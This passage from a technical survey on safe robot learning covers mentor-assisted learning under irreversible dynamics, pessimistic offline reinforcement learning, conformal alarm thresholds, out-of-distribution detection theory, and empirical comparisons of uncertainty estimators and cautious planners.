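That theorem compares the learner with the mentor on the same sequence of states, so it doesn't count the harm if the learner reaches a bad state that the mentor would never have reached. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) removes this limitation. The learner and mentor start from the same state, and their own actions then determine which states they reach. Nobody resets the learner after an error, and the learner's regret is the difference between the mentor's total reward and its own.

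A problem called "Heaven or Hell" shows why a learner may need to ask for help. One of two untried actions leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. Nothing the learner has seen distinguishes them, so trying either one risks low reward forever, while avoiding both gives up the chance of high reward forever. The learner can solve the problem by asking a mentor one question.

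The main theorem gives an algorithm whose regret per step and share of steps spent asking for help both approach zero, under much the same conditions as before. Local generalisation now applies to the probabilities of reaching each next state. If the learner copies the mentor's action from a similar state, it must end up in roughly the same places as the mentor would have. The proof constructs the algorithm from any standard method for predicting the mentor's actions, adapted to learn only from the answers it asks for, with the distance check added. The last step shows that if a learner avoids catastrophe in the earlier sense under every definition of catastrophe that satisfies local generalisation, it also stays close to the mentor's path and therefore earns nearly as much reward.

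The bound on the share of steps at which the learner asks for help falls slowly as the run gets longer. With *n* state variables and a run of *T* steps, the bound on the number of questions grows as *T* to the power (2*n* + 1)/(2*n* + 2). Leaving out constants and logarithms, that is about 250,000 questions in a million steps for the cart and about 760,000 for a robot with 24 variables. The bound falls to a tenth of the steps only when the run lasts 10¹⁰ steps for the cart and 10⁵⁰ for the robot. These are upper bounds, and a learner may need far fewer questions. Plaut and colleagues expect that a set of recordings at the start would help a great deal, because the learner would no longer have to cover the whole space by asking. They assume a mentor who always answers in time, which an overloaded person may not do.

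### Pessimism with a fixed dataset

A learner often has nobody to ask for help. In offline reinforcement learning, it receives a fixed set of recorded states, actions and rewards, and must find a policy that earns as much reward as possible without trying any actions itself. The learner can outperform whoever made the recordings, which plain imitation usually cannot do, but it can also fail badly.

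Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, describe a simple failure. One action always gives a reward of 0.5. Every other action gives a reward of 1 a quarter of the time and otherwise 0, so its average reward is 0.25. Suppose the dataset holds 990 trials of the best action and one trial each of ten others. There is a 94% chance that at least one of those ten trials gave a reward of 1. A learner that picks the action with the highest average in the data will then choose an action whose only trial gave 1, even though 99% of the data come from the best action. It will receive an average of 0.25 per step instead of the estimated 1.

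A learner that picks the action with the highest estimate tends to pick an overestimate, because its choice depends on the same errors that make its estimates wrong. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, call this dependence spurious correlation. The largest overestimates are for the actions with the fewest trials. The problem gets worse in tasks with many steps, which have more combinations of state and action for the learner to overestimate.

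The remedy is to subtract a penalty that shrinks as the number of trials grows. Rashidinejad and colleagues use a penalty of √(ln(2*A*/δ) / (2*N*)) for an action with *N* trials, where *A* is the number of actions and δ is the allowed probability of error. With 11 actions and δ = 0.05, the penalty is 0.055 for the good action and 1.74 for an action with a single trial. The good action then scores 0.445 and a lucky single-trial action scores −0.74, so the learner picks the good action.

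This works in general when the penalty for each action is at least as large as the error in its estimate. Each action's score is then no higher than its true value, and falls below it by at most twice the penalty. Because the learner picks the action with the highest score, the true value of its choice is at least the best action's true value minus twice the best action's penalty. The bound on the learner's loss therefore depends only on the best action's penalty. In the example, the learner can lose at most 0.11, however little it knows about the ten alternatives.

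Jin and colleagues extended this to tasks with many steps. Their algorithm starts at the last step and works backwards. At each step it estimates the reward still to come from each state and action, subtracts the penalty and picks the best action. The total loss is at most twice the sum of the penalties the best policy would meet along its own path. They point out that the penalty is the exploration bonus with its sign reversed, so the algorithm assumes the worst about what is unknown rather than the best.

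The coverage ratio measures how well a dataset represents a policy. Let *d*(*s*, *a*) be the share of time the policy spends taking action *a* in state *s*, and let *p*(*s*, *a*) be the share of the data with that state and action. The coverage ratio is the largest value of *d*(*s*, *a*)/*p*(*s*, *a*). If a good cart controller spends 10% of its time pushing left near the end of the track, and such pushes make up 2% of the data, its ratio is at least 5. If the policy takes an action in some state and the data contain no example of that action in that state, the ratio is infinite.

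Earlier guarantees usually required a small ratio for every possible policy. For the cart, that includes policies that drop the pole in every possible way, so the data would have to include all those failures. A pessimistic learner needs a small ratio only for one good policy. In the example with 11 actions, always taking the good action has a ratio of about 1.01, while always taking one of the rare actions has a ratio of 1,000. The bound that Rashidinejad and colleagues prove for such problems grows with the square root of the ratio, so using the good action's ratio instead of a rare action's makes the bound about 31 times smaller. The learner will do about as well as any policy that the data cover, even if that policy isn't the best one.

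If the data cover no good policy, pessimism can't find one, and Jin and colleagues proved that no other method can reliably do so. Even with good data, pessimism isn't always the best method. In problems with a single state, if the best action appears in more than half of the data, copying the most common action reduces the expected loss exponentially with the amount of data, much faster than the pessimistic rule does. That advantage largely disappears in problems with several states.

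A more serious problem for robots is finding a valid penalty, which must be at least as large as the error for every state and action. Counting trials provides one when there are few states. Jin and colleagues also derive one for tasks in which rewards and transitions are linear functions of known features. Their penalty is large for combinations of features that are rare in the data. There is no comparable formula for neural networks. Smit (2021), in *Know what it does not know*, called uncertainty estimation in that setting "highly non-trivial". Practical algorithms such as MOPO, which subtracts an uncertainty penalty inside a learned model, use an estimate without proof that it is large enough.

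### Setting an alarm threshold from past runs

Conformal prediction turns a distance or disagreement score into a decision by setting the threshold at which an alarm should sound. It works with any score, including one from a neural network whose inner workings nobody understands.

Suppose engineers have 99 recordings of successful runs and want false alarms in at most 5% of future successful runs. They compute one score for each recording, such as the highest disagreement within an ensemble during the run, and set the threshold at the 95th smallest score. The alarm sounds when a new run's score exceeds the threshold.

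If the new run is successful and comes from the same source as the 99 recordings, its score is equally likely to land in any of the 100 places in the combined order. It exceeds the 95th smallest of the old scores only if it lands in one of the top five places, which has a 5% chance. This calculation doesn't depend on how the scores are distributed or how good the model is. It does need at least 19 recordings, because with fewer, even the highest past score is too low a threshold to guarantee 5%.

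The 5% is also an average over the sets of recordings that the engineers might have collected. With one particular set of 99, the false-alarm rate will typically be between 3% and 7%. The 5% rate applies to whole runs. If engineers set a 5% rate for each of 200 checks during a run, and the checks were independent, nearly every successful run would trigger an alarm. Using the highest score in each run avoids this. A threshold that changes over the course of the run can also avoid it, and the failure detector FAIL-Detect uses one.

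New runs must resemble the recorded ones because otherwise the ranks are no longer equally likely. If a robot moves to a kitchen with dimmer lights and all its scores go up, the alarm could sound on every run, including those that would have ended well. Scores can also go down, for example when a camera loses focus. It may then produce images with little detail, on which all the models in an ensemble agree, and the alarm would sound too rarely.

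The method does not limit missed failures, because it uses no data from failed runs. If the score were a random number unrelated to the robot, the 5% guarantee on false alarms would still hold exactly, but the monitor would miss 95% of failures. The number of failures a monitor catches depends entirely on whether failed runs score higher than successful ones. Engineers could bound the miss rate by applying the same procedure to 99 recorded failures, but the resulting threshold would not limit false alarms. The bound would also cover only future failures of the recorded kinds, and the main reason for having a monitor is to catch unfamiliar ones.

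### Detecting unfamiliar inputs without assumptions

*Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) examines whether a detector can, in principle, learn from ordinary data alone to recognise anything else. In the usual formulation, the learner sees samples from a familiar distribution during training. At test time it receives a mixture of inputs from that distribution and from a second one it has never seen, and must tell them apart.

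No detector can always be right about inputs that could come from either the training distribution or a different one. Fang and colleagues also found impossibility results for cases where the two distributions never overlap. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang (2024) stresses that some conditions of the impossibility theorems may not hold in practice, and gives conditions under which detection is learnable.

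Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, sharpened both the negative and the positive results. Fang and colleagues had conjectured that detection would be learnable whenever some sufficiently simple detector could perfectly separate familiar from unfamiliar inputs. Garov and Chaudhuri disproved this with a family of cases. In each case, familiar inputs are spread over the numbers from 0 to 1 with one value missing, and every unfamiliar input has that value. A perfect detector exists, since it only has to reject one number, but no finite set of familiar samples is enough to identify that number.

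They also proved that if a share α of test inputs is unfamiliar, no method can guarantee an error rate below α(1 − α) for every pair of distributions that don't overlap. When α is 10%, this limit is 9%. A detector that never raises an alarm is wrong 10% of the time, so in the worst case no amount of data or computing power can improve on it by more than one percentage point.

Positive results are possible when the learner can make assumptions about where unfamiliar inputs lie. Suppose every unfamiliar input is more than a known distance τ from every familiar one. A detector that accepts every input within τ of a training sample and rejects all others will then never accept an unfamiliar input, and its false alarms become rarer as the samples fill the familiar region. The number of samples needed depends on the size of that region and, in the worst case, grows exponentially with the number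 of variables, as in the counting argument for states.

Garov and Chaudhuri analyzed several such assumptions. In the table, "convex" means that a region contains the straight line between any two of its points, and "smooth" means that a density changes no faster than a known rate.

| Assumption about the two kinds of input | Can a detector learn to separate them? | Can one know in advance how many samples are enough? |
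|---|---|---|
| They do not overlap | Not in general | No |
| They are more than a known distance apart | Yes | Only if the familiar region has a known maximum size |
| They do not overlap, and one kind has a smooth density | Yes | Only if the familiar region has a known maximum size |
| They do not overlap, and the familiar region is convex | Not in general, with two or more variables | No |
| As in the row above, and familiar inputs have a density | Yes | Not in general, with two or more variables |

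The third column matters to an engineer deciding when to stop collecting data. Where the answer is no, the detector will eventually be accurate, but no sample size fixed in advance is enough for every case that fits the assumption.

These theorems concern the worst case and don't show that detectors fail in practice. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical methods may succeed because real data and common benchmarks have helpful properties, such as a clear gap between familiar and unfamiliar images. If so, a good benchmark result is evidence that a detector will recognize unfamiliar inputs as far from the familiar data as those in the benchmark, but much weaker evidence that it will recognize closer ones.

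### Where the measure of similarity comes from

Every guarantee in this section depends on an assumption about which cases resemble each other. The bar owner relies on the list of rules, which determines what one evening implies about the next. The learner with a mentor relies on distance, Jin and colleagues' pessimistic method relies on a set of features, and a conformal threshold relies on future runs being like the recorded ones. The proofs take these assumptions as given, so they can't show that the assumptions fit the machine.

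Plaut and colleagues illustrate the problem with a medical example. Spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm on an X-ray usually carry a similar risk of cancer, so advice about one should suit the other. If the risk jumps at 3 mm, however, size in millimetres is a poor measure of similarity. If treating the larger spot like the smaller one lowers the patient's chance of survival by five percentage points, then *L* must be at least 0.5 per millimetre. The learner would then need a past answer about a spot that differs in size from the new one by less than 0.002 mm to keep the loss below 0.001. A better description of the X-ray would place the two spots far apart, but someone has to know about the jump to construct it.

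Unfamiliar inputs are harder to detect in camera images. Doubling the brightness changes almost every pixel, yet the classifier that Guérin and colleagues tested still got most of the brighter images right. A child at the edge of a road may change only a few pixels. A detector that compares raw pixels would rate the brighter image as less familiar than the one with the child, so engineers usually measure distance between a neural network's internal representations instead. But the network learns these representations from familiar data, so they may not capture differences that didn't matter in that data.

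The learner in the 2025 theorem doesn't have to know *L* or construct the description. It needs only the exact distance from the current state to the nearest relevant state in which it asked for help. Plaut and colleagues compare this to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar states, which they call "a major open problem".

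## Tests of whether the estimates notice unfamiliar states

Nobody has a perfect detector of unfamiliar states, so engineers rely on uncertainty estimates that should rise as a state becomes less like the training data. Several kinds are common, and each can stay low even when the state is unfamiliar.

### How each estimate works

The simplest estimate is disagreement within an ensemble. Suppose three networks, trained separately on the same recordings, each output a push for the cart on a scale from 0 to 1. Outputs of 0.48, 0.50 and 0.52 have a standard deviation of 0.02. Outputs of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 have a standard deviation of 0.4, which would trigger an alarm set at 0.1. Training pushes the networks toward similar outputs where there are data, but elsewhere they can differ because they started from different random weights. The alarm would miss an error that all three networks share, such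 as an output of 0.9 when the right push is 0.2, because the standard deviation would be zero.

Dropout needs only one network. During training, it switches off a random selection of neurons at each step, which stops the network from depending too heavily on any of them. Engineers normally turn dropout off after training, but if they leave it on, the same input gives a slightly different output on each pass, and the spread over ten or more passes serves as the uncertainty estimate.

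Random network distillation trains one network, the predictor, to reproduce the outputs of another, the target, on the training states. The target has random weights that never change. The predictor's squared error on a new state is the uncertainty estimate. The target's outputs mean nothing in themselves, but they are useful because the predictor has not been trained to match them where there is no data.

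Zanger, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference*, proved that for infinitely wide networks, half of the expected squared error between predictor and target equals the variance of an ensemble. That expectation is an average over random starting weights, so a particular predictor can still match its target by luck. Under the distribution they derive, an estimate based on a single output falls below a tenth of its average value about 25% of the time at any given state, compared with about 0.02% for an estimate based on ten outputs. The same percentages apply to ensembles of two and eleven networks, respectively.

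A Laplace approximation describes the plausible weights of a trained network by a bell curve centred on the trained values, narrow in directions where changing the weights quickly worsens the fit to the data. To save computation, engineers usually apply it only to the last layer, which computes a weighted sum of features from the earlier layers. Suppose that across 999 training examples, one feature is always 1 and another is always 0. With a noise variance of 1 and a standard penalty on large weights, the first feature's weight has a variance of 1/1000 and the second's has a variance of 1. A state that activates the second feature therefore gets a much higher uncertainty estimate. But the method treats the earlier layers as certain, so if they turn an unfamiliar state into familiar features, the estimate stays low.

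An evidential network outputs its own uncertainty in one pass. In the version for continuous quantities, it outputs a prediction *m* and three further numbers, ν, α and β. The estimated noise variance is β/(α − 1), and the epistemic variance is

β / (ν(α − 1)),

so ν acts like a number of observations. If the noise variance is 1, the epistemic variance is 0.01 when ν is 100 and 2 when ν is 0.5. Training penalises a large ν where the prediction is wrong. In a region without data there are no errors to penalise, so the value of ν there is an extrapolation like any other output.

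*Deep Evidential Regression* (2019) introduced this version as a method that needs neither repeated sampling nor examples of unfamiliar data. Its theoretical basis is weak. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Evidential Regression* (Meinert, Gawlikowski and Lavin, 2022) calls it a heuristic. *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues, 2024) argues that evidential estimates of epistemic uncertainty are relative rather than absolute. A relative score can still rank states, but someone has to find a threshold for it by testing. Evidential classifiers can also stall in training, according to *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models* (2025). If the penalty on misplaced evidence is too strong, many training examples end up with almost no evidence, and the usual training signal vanishes for those examples.

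The last kind of estimate measures distance or density directly, by comparing the network's internal representation of a new state with its representations of the training states. A common choice is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a point is from the average in units of the data's own spread in that direction. Another comes from Gaussian processes, a statistical method in which nearby points have similar values. With a single training example at distance *d*, the estimate is

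1 − exp(−*d*²/ℓ²) / (1 + λ),

where ℓ sets the scale of distance and λ is a small constant. For λ = 0.01, the estimate is 0.01 at the example itself, 0.64 at a distance of ℓ and 0.9999 at 3ℓ. It is certain to be high far from the data, which none of the other methods guarantees. But "far" refers to the network's representation, which may leave out a difference that matters.

### Varying only the coverage

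An uncertainty estimate can be high in an unfamiliar state for reasons other than unfamiliarity, such as more noise than in the training states or a harder task. A test can isolate the effect of unfamiliarity by estimating uncertainty in the same states each time and changing only how much of the training data lies near them.

*A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* (2026) describes such a design, which sorts the points in a dataset by their Mahalanobis distance from the centre and divides them into five shells of equal size. In one version, the training points come evenly from all five shells. In the other, none come from the outermost shell, but the total number is the same, so about 20% of the test points lie in a region without training data. Epistemic uncertainty should rise in that region and aleatoric uncertainty should stay the same.

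*SEVI* (Shithil and Liu, 2026) reports a coverage test on a real robot arm that learns to plug a USB connector into a motherboard. A second network, the safety critic, estimates the risk that a proposed movement will lead to a violation, such as excessive force or entry into a forbidden area. It is an evidential network, so it also outputs its epistemic uncertainty about that risk.

The arm sometimes got stuck in a narrow space between two video ports. Shithil and Liu collected 200 recordings of this failure and trained critics on 20, 100 or all 200 of them, three critics for each amount. They then used all nine critics to score the same 50 further recordings over the 100 steps before the arm got stuck. Throughout those steps, average uncertainty was highest for the critics trained on 20 recordings, lower for those trained on 100 and lowest for those trained on 200.

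A working estimate should behave this way, but the test leaves two gaps. Even the 10% critics had 20 examples of the failure, so the result doesn't show how the estimate behaves where there are none. The training sets with fewer failure examples also had less data overall, so an estimate that fell everywhere as the amount of data grew would have passed too. Scoring a second region whose coverage stayed fixed would have ruled this out.

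Shithil and Liu also tested whether acting on the estimate helped. When the risk or the uncertainty exceeds its threshold, a recovery policy takes over and moves the arm somewhere safer. The recovery policy learned from recordings of a person steering the arm away from near-failures. The table gives the average number of unsafe events during training on the USB task and two simulated tasks.

| What triggers recovery | Pulling a block from a stack (simulated) | Carrying a nut to a peg (simulated) | USB insertion (real arm) |
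|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 270 | 450 | 56 |
| High risk | 234 | 360 | 32 |
| High risk or high uncertainty | 154 | 310 | 15 |

On the USB task, adding the uncertainty trigger also raised the final success rate from 66% to 83%. But across the three tasks, using uncertainty alone led to more unsafe events than using predicted risk alone. The combined trigger led to 31% fewer unsafe events than uncertainty alone and 24% fewer than risk alone.

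Every version used the same recovery policy, so the quality of that policy can't explain the gain, but using it more often might explain some of the gain. Shithil and Liu kept the risk threshold fixed when they added the uncertainty trigger, so the combined version intervenes whenever the risk-only version would, and in other cases too. Lowering the risk threshold would also have produced more interventions. Comparing the versions at equal intervention rates would show how much the uncertainty estimate contributes.

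Shithil and Liu compared their evidential critic with an ensemble of five critics and with dropout over ten passes. After they added new objects and rearranged the cables around the motherboard, the evidential critic caught 57% of unsafe runs and wrongly flagged 9% of safe ones. The ensemble caught 43% and wrongly flagged 15%, and dropout caught 40% and wrongly flagged 23%. They emphasise that their critic is faster, at 2.6 milliseconds per decision against 8.2 for the ensemble, but the difference hardly matters on this task because the arm chooses only ten actions a second.

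### Comparisons in reinforcement learning

Dropout had done badly in earlier work. Sedlmeier, Gabor and colleagues (2019), in *Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to find their way across a grid of 12 by 4 squares with a wall down the middle. In training, the agent always started in the left half and the goal was in the right half. In the test, the agent started in the right half and the goal was in the left. They compared dropout with bootstrapped ensembles, a kind of ensemble that needs less computation, in which ten outputs share most of one network and each learns from its own random selection of the data.

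The ensembles' uncertainty was higher in the mirrored grid than in the familiar one throughout 10,000 episodes of training, and it fell in the familiar grid as the data accumulated. With dropout, uncertainty was sometimes higher in the mirrored grid early on, but later it was higher in the familiar grid, where it sometimes even increased with training. One explanation, which Sedlmeier and colleagues take from earlier work by Ian Osband, is that a fixed dropout rate switches off the same share of neurons however much data the network has seen, so the uncertainty need not shrink. But a version that learns its own dropout rates did no better.

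A year later, Sedlmeier, Gabor and colleagues, in *Uncertainty-based Out-of-Distribution Classification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the single swap with graded changes. In a spacecraft-landing game, they moved the landing pad further from its training positions in five stages. They scored each detector by F1, which combines the share of unfamiliar states it catches with the share of its alarms that are right, and equals 1 for a perfect detector. The ensembles' scores generally rose as the pad moved further, reaching 0.903 at the last stage. Dropout's scores varied widely and showed no clear relation to the distance.

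These were small problems, and the advantage of ensembles did not carry over to every learning method. In *How to Enable Uncertainty Estimation in Proximal Policy Optimization*, Bykovets, Metz and colleagues (2022) tested PPO, a widely used algorithm, on four simulated walking and swimming robots and four Atari games. They measured how often an unfamiliar state had a higher uncertainty score than a familiar one, so guessing gives 0.5. On a four-legged robot called Ant, using disagreement about expected reward as the uncertainty score gave a result of 0.17 for an ensemble of four networks and 0.31 for dropout, both worse than guessing. In the games, the ensemble's results were between 0.49 and 0.59.

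The ensembles had barely learned the tasks, however. On Ant they earned a reward of about 990, compared with 5,190 for a single ordinary network. PPO requires each policy to learn from its own recent experience, but these networks learned from a shared pool. Their results are therefore weak evidence about ensembles of competent policies. The ensemble's near-perfect score of 0.97 on a two-legged robot was also misleading. Its policy had collapsed and produced hardly any variety in the familiar states, which made the unfamiliar ones easy to pick out. The best all-round method in these tests was Masksembles, which switches off neurons in a few fixed patterns instead of at random. It scored between 0.58 and 0.88.

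Random network distillation has a different weakness. Yoshioka and Hashimoto (2023), in *Reliability Quantification of Deep Reinforcement Learning-based Control*, trained a controller to steer a moving point to a goal inside a square, then tested it from starting positions well outside the square. When they applied the method to the raw state, its estimates didn't match how much experience the controller had in each area. The estimates matched better when the method used features the controller had learned.

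Yoshioka and Hashimoto also mapped the estimate before any training, when every state is unfamiliar, and found that it was already low in some areas. If the training data never include such an area, nothing in the method raises the estimate there. The scale of the estimate also depends on the random starting weights, so a threshold that suits one pair of networks may not suit another. They propose starting with two identical networks and training one to differ from the other on familiar states. Their difference begins at zero everywhere and grows only with experience.

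The finding comes from one simple task and is compatible with the theorem of Zanger and colleagues, which describes the average over many random starts. By the figures above, more outputs should make accidental low spots much rarer. The design of the networks also matters. *Expert-Free Online Transfer Learning in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that with too few features, the method generalises too much from one state to another. Random network distillation can still be useful in practice. In simulated robot tasks with unfamiliar goals, *What is Essential for Unseen Goal Generalization of Offline Goal-conditioned RL?* (2023) reports average success rates of 66.0% for a learner that used it to weight its data, 67.9% for one that used an ensemble, and 62.1% for an earlier method.

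### Uncertainty that shrinks with the number of steps

Many recent robot policies produce actions by flow matching. The policy starts with random numbers and turns them into a short sequence of movements in *T* small steps. At each step, a network outputs a velocity, and the policy adds 1/*T* times that velocity to the numbers. An uncertainty estimate has to account for how uncertainty in the network's weights carries through all of these steps.

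An earlier method, BayesDiff, does this with a Laplace approximation over the last layer. *Coherent Moment Propagation* (Saavedra-Ruiz, Li and colleagues, 2026) proved that BayesDiff's estimate shrinks towards zero as the number of steps grows. For example, suppose the velocity is off by the same unknown amount at every step, with variance σ². Each step adds 1/*T* of this error, so after *T* steps the action is off by the whole amount and its variance is σ². BayesDiff in effect draws new weights at every step, which turns the one persistent error into *T* independent errors that partly cancel. Each contributes a variance of σ²/*T*², for a total of only σ²/*T*.

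Doubling the number of steps to get more accurate actions therefore halves the reported uncertainty, even though the training data are the same. In a two-dimensional example with 100 steps, Saavedra-Ruiz and colleagues computed a reference variance by drawing 4,000 sets of weights and keeping each set fixed from start to finish. BayesDiff's variance was 1/46 of the reference. The ratio need not be exactly 1/100 because the velocity can also stretch or shrink errors from earlier steps.

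The correction tracks the covariance between the weights and the partly finished action, because the same weight errors have affected every step so far. Saavedra-Ruiz and colleagues give two versions. One approximates each step by a straight line, and the other passes a set of carefully placed points through the network to capture curvature. Both came within 1% of the reference in the two-dimensional example.

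On robomimic, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, BayesDiff underestimated the variance and also ranked observations incorrectly by uncertainty. It recovered between 6% and 23% of the reference variance, depending on the task. If every estimate were too small by the same factor, an alarm could still work with a lower threshold, but lowering the threshold can't correct the ranking. When Saavedra-Ruiz and colleagues checked which observations BayesDiff ranked as most and least uncertain, at most 40% were right, and the ranking changed with the number of steps. The corrected method got 77% to 93% right.

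These comparisons show that the new method computes the Laplace variance accurately, but a test on RoboLab, a more realistic simulator, suggests that the variance may not respond to unfamiliar inputs. Saavedra-Ruiz and colleagues kept the camera images fixed and made the instructions progressively vaguer. With the ordinary last layer, every method's uncertainty barely changed. The last layer receives only the features needed to predict a velocity, and most of the difference in wording had apparently been lost before reaching it.

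They then added the policy's own image and language features to the last layer, with their weights set to zero so that the robot's actions didn't change. Every method but one now gave higher uncertainty estimates for vaguer instructions. Even BayesDiff's estimate rose, so the choice of features mattered more than the correction in this test. Vague instructions can be ambiguous as well as unfamiliar, so the result shows that the estimate responds to the wording, but not whether it responds to unfamiliarity.

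On LIBERO, a simulator of household tasks, the curvature version predicted failures with 79.4% accuracy, the best of the methods that work from a single trained policy. On robomimic it matched the best of these methods, but ensembles of two separately trained policies did better. Using the corrected estimate to choose new training demonstrations raised the success rate by an average of 3.5 percentage points over choosing them at random. All these results come from simulation. The method is also slow, taking 1.85 seconds per decision with one large policy and 3.38 seconds with another that plans more movements at once. Even the fastest alternative needed half a second, which is too long for a robot that must react to a slipping object.

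### Whether an ensemble is necessary

Keller, Bloße and colleagues (2026), in *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies*, asked whether a single policy could provide uncertainty estimates as useful as those of an ensemble. They used SmolVLA, a small vision-language-action model, on ten LIBERO tasks. They estimated uncertainty with the Gaussian-process distance described above, computing it once from the features of the model's vision-language part and once from those of the part that produces actions. Neither version requires further training of the policy.

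For each task, Keller and colleagues compared average uncertainty with the policy's success rate. A good estimate is high where success is low, and a score of 1 would mean that uncertainty rose in exactly the order that success fell. The vision-language version scored 0.77 and the action version 0.75, the same as the best estimate from a two-policy ensemble. When the estimates were used to choose which demonstrations to request, the policy reached 65.7% success with the vision-language version, compared with 61.9% with that ensemble estimate and 54.7% with random choice. Keller and colleagues caution that three training runs can't establish a consistent advantage. The saving in computation is clearer, since scoring 500 starting situations took 0.8 minutes instead of 38.8.

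They then tried a score that is not an uncertainty estimate, the number of demonstrations of each task in the training data. It scored 0.82, at least as well as every estimate. At the start of the experiment, the policy had demonstrations for three of the ten tasks. It succeeded in 70% to 88% of runs on those three and almost always failed on the other seven, so any score that separates tasks with demonstrations from tasks without them will do very well on this test. But the number of demonstrations can't be used to detect a moved camera or dimmed lights, because it stays the same when those conditions change.

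Within a single task, the estimates were much less informative. After ten rounds of added demonstrations, the probability that a failed run had a higher score than a successful one was 0.61 for the action version, 0.57 for the vision-language version and 0.55 for the ensemble. This was partly because about 44% of the variation in outcomes came from chance differences between repeated runs of the same starting situation, which no score computed before the run could predict.

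To create larger differences within tasks, Keller and colleagues changed the starting observations in 17 ways. On average, the action version ranked the changed observation above an unchanged one 86% of the time, compared with 81% for the vision-language version and 80% for the ensemble. But when the robot's reported hand position was wrong by 3 centimetres, the vision-language version scored 0.50, no better than guessing, while a separate estimate based only on the position readings scored 1.00. When the instruction belonged to another task whose objects weren't in the scene, the words and the images were each familiar, and all the separate estimates scored 0.50. The three estimates that covered the whole observation scored between 0.93 and 1.00.

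Detection scores only partly predicted how much a change reduced success. The action version scored 0.97 at detecting a single typo in an instruction word that didn't name an object, but only 0.66 at detecting a 90-degree rotation of the target object. Across all the changes tested, detection and loss of success had a rank correlation of 0.75 to 0.79. Even so, success fell by less than 20 percentage points under some changes that the action version detected almost perfectly, and by about 40 under some that it detected only moderately.

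Keller and colleagues also handed the most uncertain situations to a second policy, trained to cope with many of these changes. On a scale where random choice scores 0 and perfect hindsight scores 1, the action version scored 0.46 within tasks and the ensemble 0.40. The benefit depended on how well the second policy handled each change. With the wrist camera blacked out, the second policy succeeded in 50% of runs and the original in none. With the target partly hidden, its success rate was 9 percentage points lower than the original's, so switching policies after a correct warning would have made the result worse.

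### The tester's choice of unfamiliar states

In all these experiments, the researchers chose in advance what would count as unfamiliar, and that choice affects the score. Bykovets and colleagues created unfamiliar states in one set of tests by adding random noise to the robot's observations, and in another by changing gravity, friction or the robot's body. The noisy states appeared to be easier to detect, so testing a detector only on noise would have made it look better than it was.

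Testers can include only changes they have thought of and can produce, so success on 17 kinds of change is weak evidence about a fault or object that nobody considered. Coverage tests limit one source of bias by scoring the same states under different training sets, but the tester still chooses the region. Shithil and Liu chose a place where they already knew the arm got stuck. They also set their alarm thresholds using 50 successful and 50 failed runs, but an engineer who has not yet seen a machine fail has no failed runs to use.

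The tester also decides how common unsafe runs are, which affects how many alarms are correct. On the rearranged motherboard, the evidential critic caught 57% of unsafe runs and flagged 9% of safe ones. At those rates, 86% of its alarms would be correct if half of all runs were unsafe. If one run in 100 were unsafe, 10,000 runs would produce 57 correct alarms and 891 false ones, so only 6% of its alarms would be correct.

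## Simulations of controllers with and without uncertainty estimates

Simulations can directly test whether an uncertainty estimate makes a machine crash less often, which a detection score doesn't show. The test runs one controller with the estimate and a matching one without it, then counts the crashes.

### The cart and pole

Schneider's experiment with the fast-moving cart is an early and unusually clean comparison of controllers with and without uncertainty estimates. Dropping the pole adds a penalty of a million to a run's total. Each time step also adds the squares of the four state variables and a small penalty for force, so time spent away from the target raises the total.

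Schneider began with a simple linear controller based on 20 data points from random pushes. It could balance the pole and bring the cart to the target from a distance of 10, though it overshot several times before coming to rest. From further away it dropped the pole. Schneider added noise to this controller's pushes, used it to record 50 data points near the target, and fitted a model that predicts how the pole and cart respond to a force. The model gives most weight to the nearest data points, and its predictions spread over a wider range where data points are sparse.

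Two planners then used this model. Each covered the state space with a grid of 9,801 points and searched for the best of 15 forces at each point. The deterministic planner treated the model's best estimate of the next state as certain. The cautious planner averaged the cost over all possible next states and counted any state beyond the edge of the grid as a dropped pole. A 1% chance of leaving the grid added 10,000 to the expected cost of a push.

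The table gives the results from a distance of 17.

| Controller | Data points behind it | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|
| Linear controller | 20 | Dropped the pole |
| Deterministic planner | 50 | Dropped the pole |
| Cautious planner, first trial | 50 | 12,393 |
| Cautious planner, second trial | 221 | 7,114 |
| Cautious planner, third trial | 272 | 6,270 |

The deterministic planner succeeded from a distance of 12, hardly better than the linear controller. From further away, the model's best route went through pole angles and speeds far from the 50 data points, where its predictions were little more than guesses. The cautious planner started with the same 50 points, but on its first trial it kept the pole within 0.13 radians (about seven degrees) of upright. It let the cart overshoot the target instead of braking hard. That run supplied data from a wider range of movements, so the next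 plan could be more aggressive. The cautious planner stopped improving after the third trial and never dropped the pole.

The planners used the same data and model, so the averaging probably explains the difference. No fallback took over during these runs. The cautious planner succeeded by choosing routes that avoided poorly known states. This is a second way to use an uncertainty estimate, and it works even where nothing could rescue the machine.

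The evidence comes from only one sequence of trials on one simulated task. The planner also treated the model's errors at successive steps as independent, and Schneider concedes that they are not. If the model underestimates how fast the pole falls at one step, it will almost certainly do so at the next. The planner therefore probably underestimated how far the cart could stray, for the same reason that BayesDiff underestimates the uncertainty of flow-matching policies.

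Later work applied probabilistic models to a physical cart. *Gaussian Processes for Data-Efficient Learning in Robotics and Control* (2015) reports that the PILCO method learned to swing up and balance a real pole from 17.5 seconds of experience. The pole starts hanging down, so a failed attempt does little harm.

### Why planning makes model errors worse

The deterministic planner did poorly for a systematic reason. A planner that picks the plan with the best predicted outcome tends to pick one whose outcome is overestimated, and the risk grows with the number of plans it compares. Jin and colleagues analysed the same problem in offline learners. *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (2026) notes that optimising a policy directly on a learned model often makes its real performance substantially worse.

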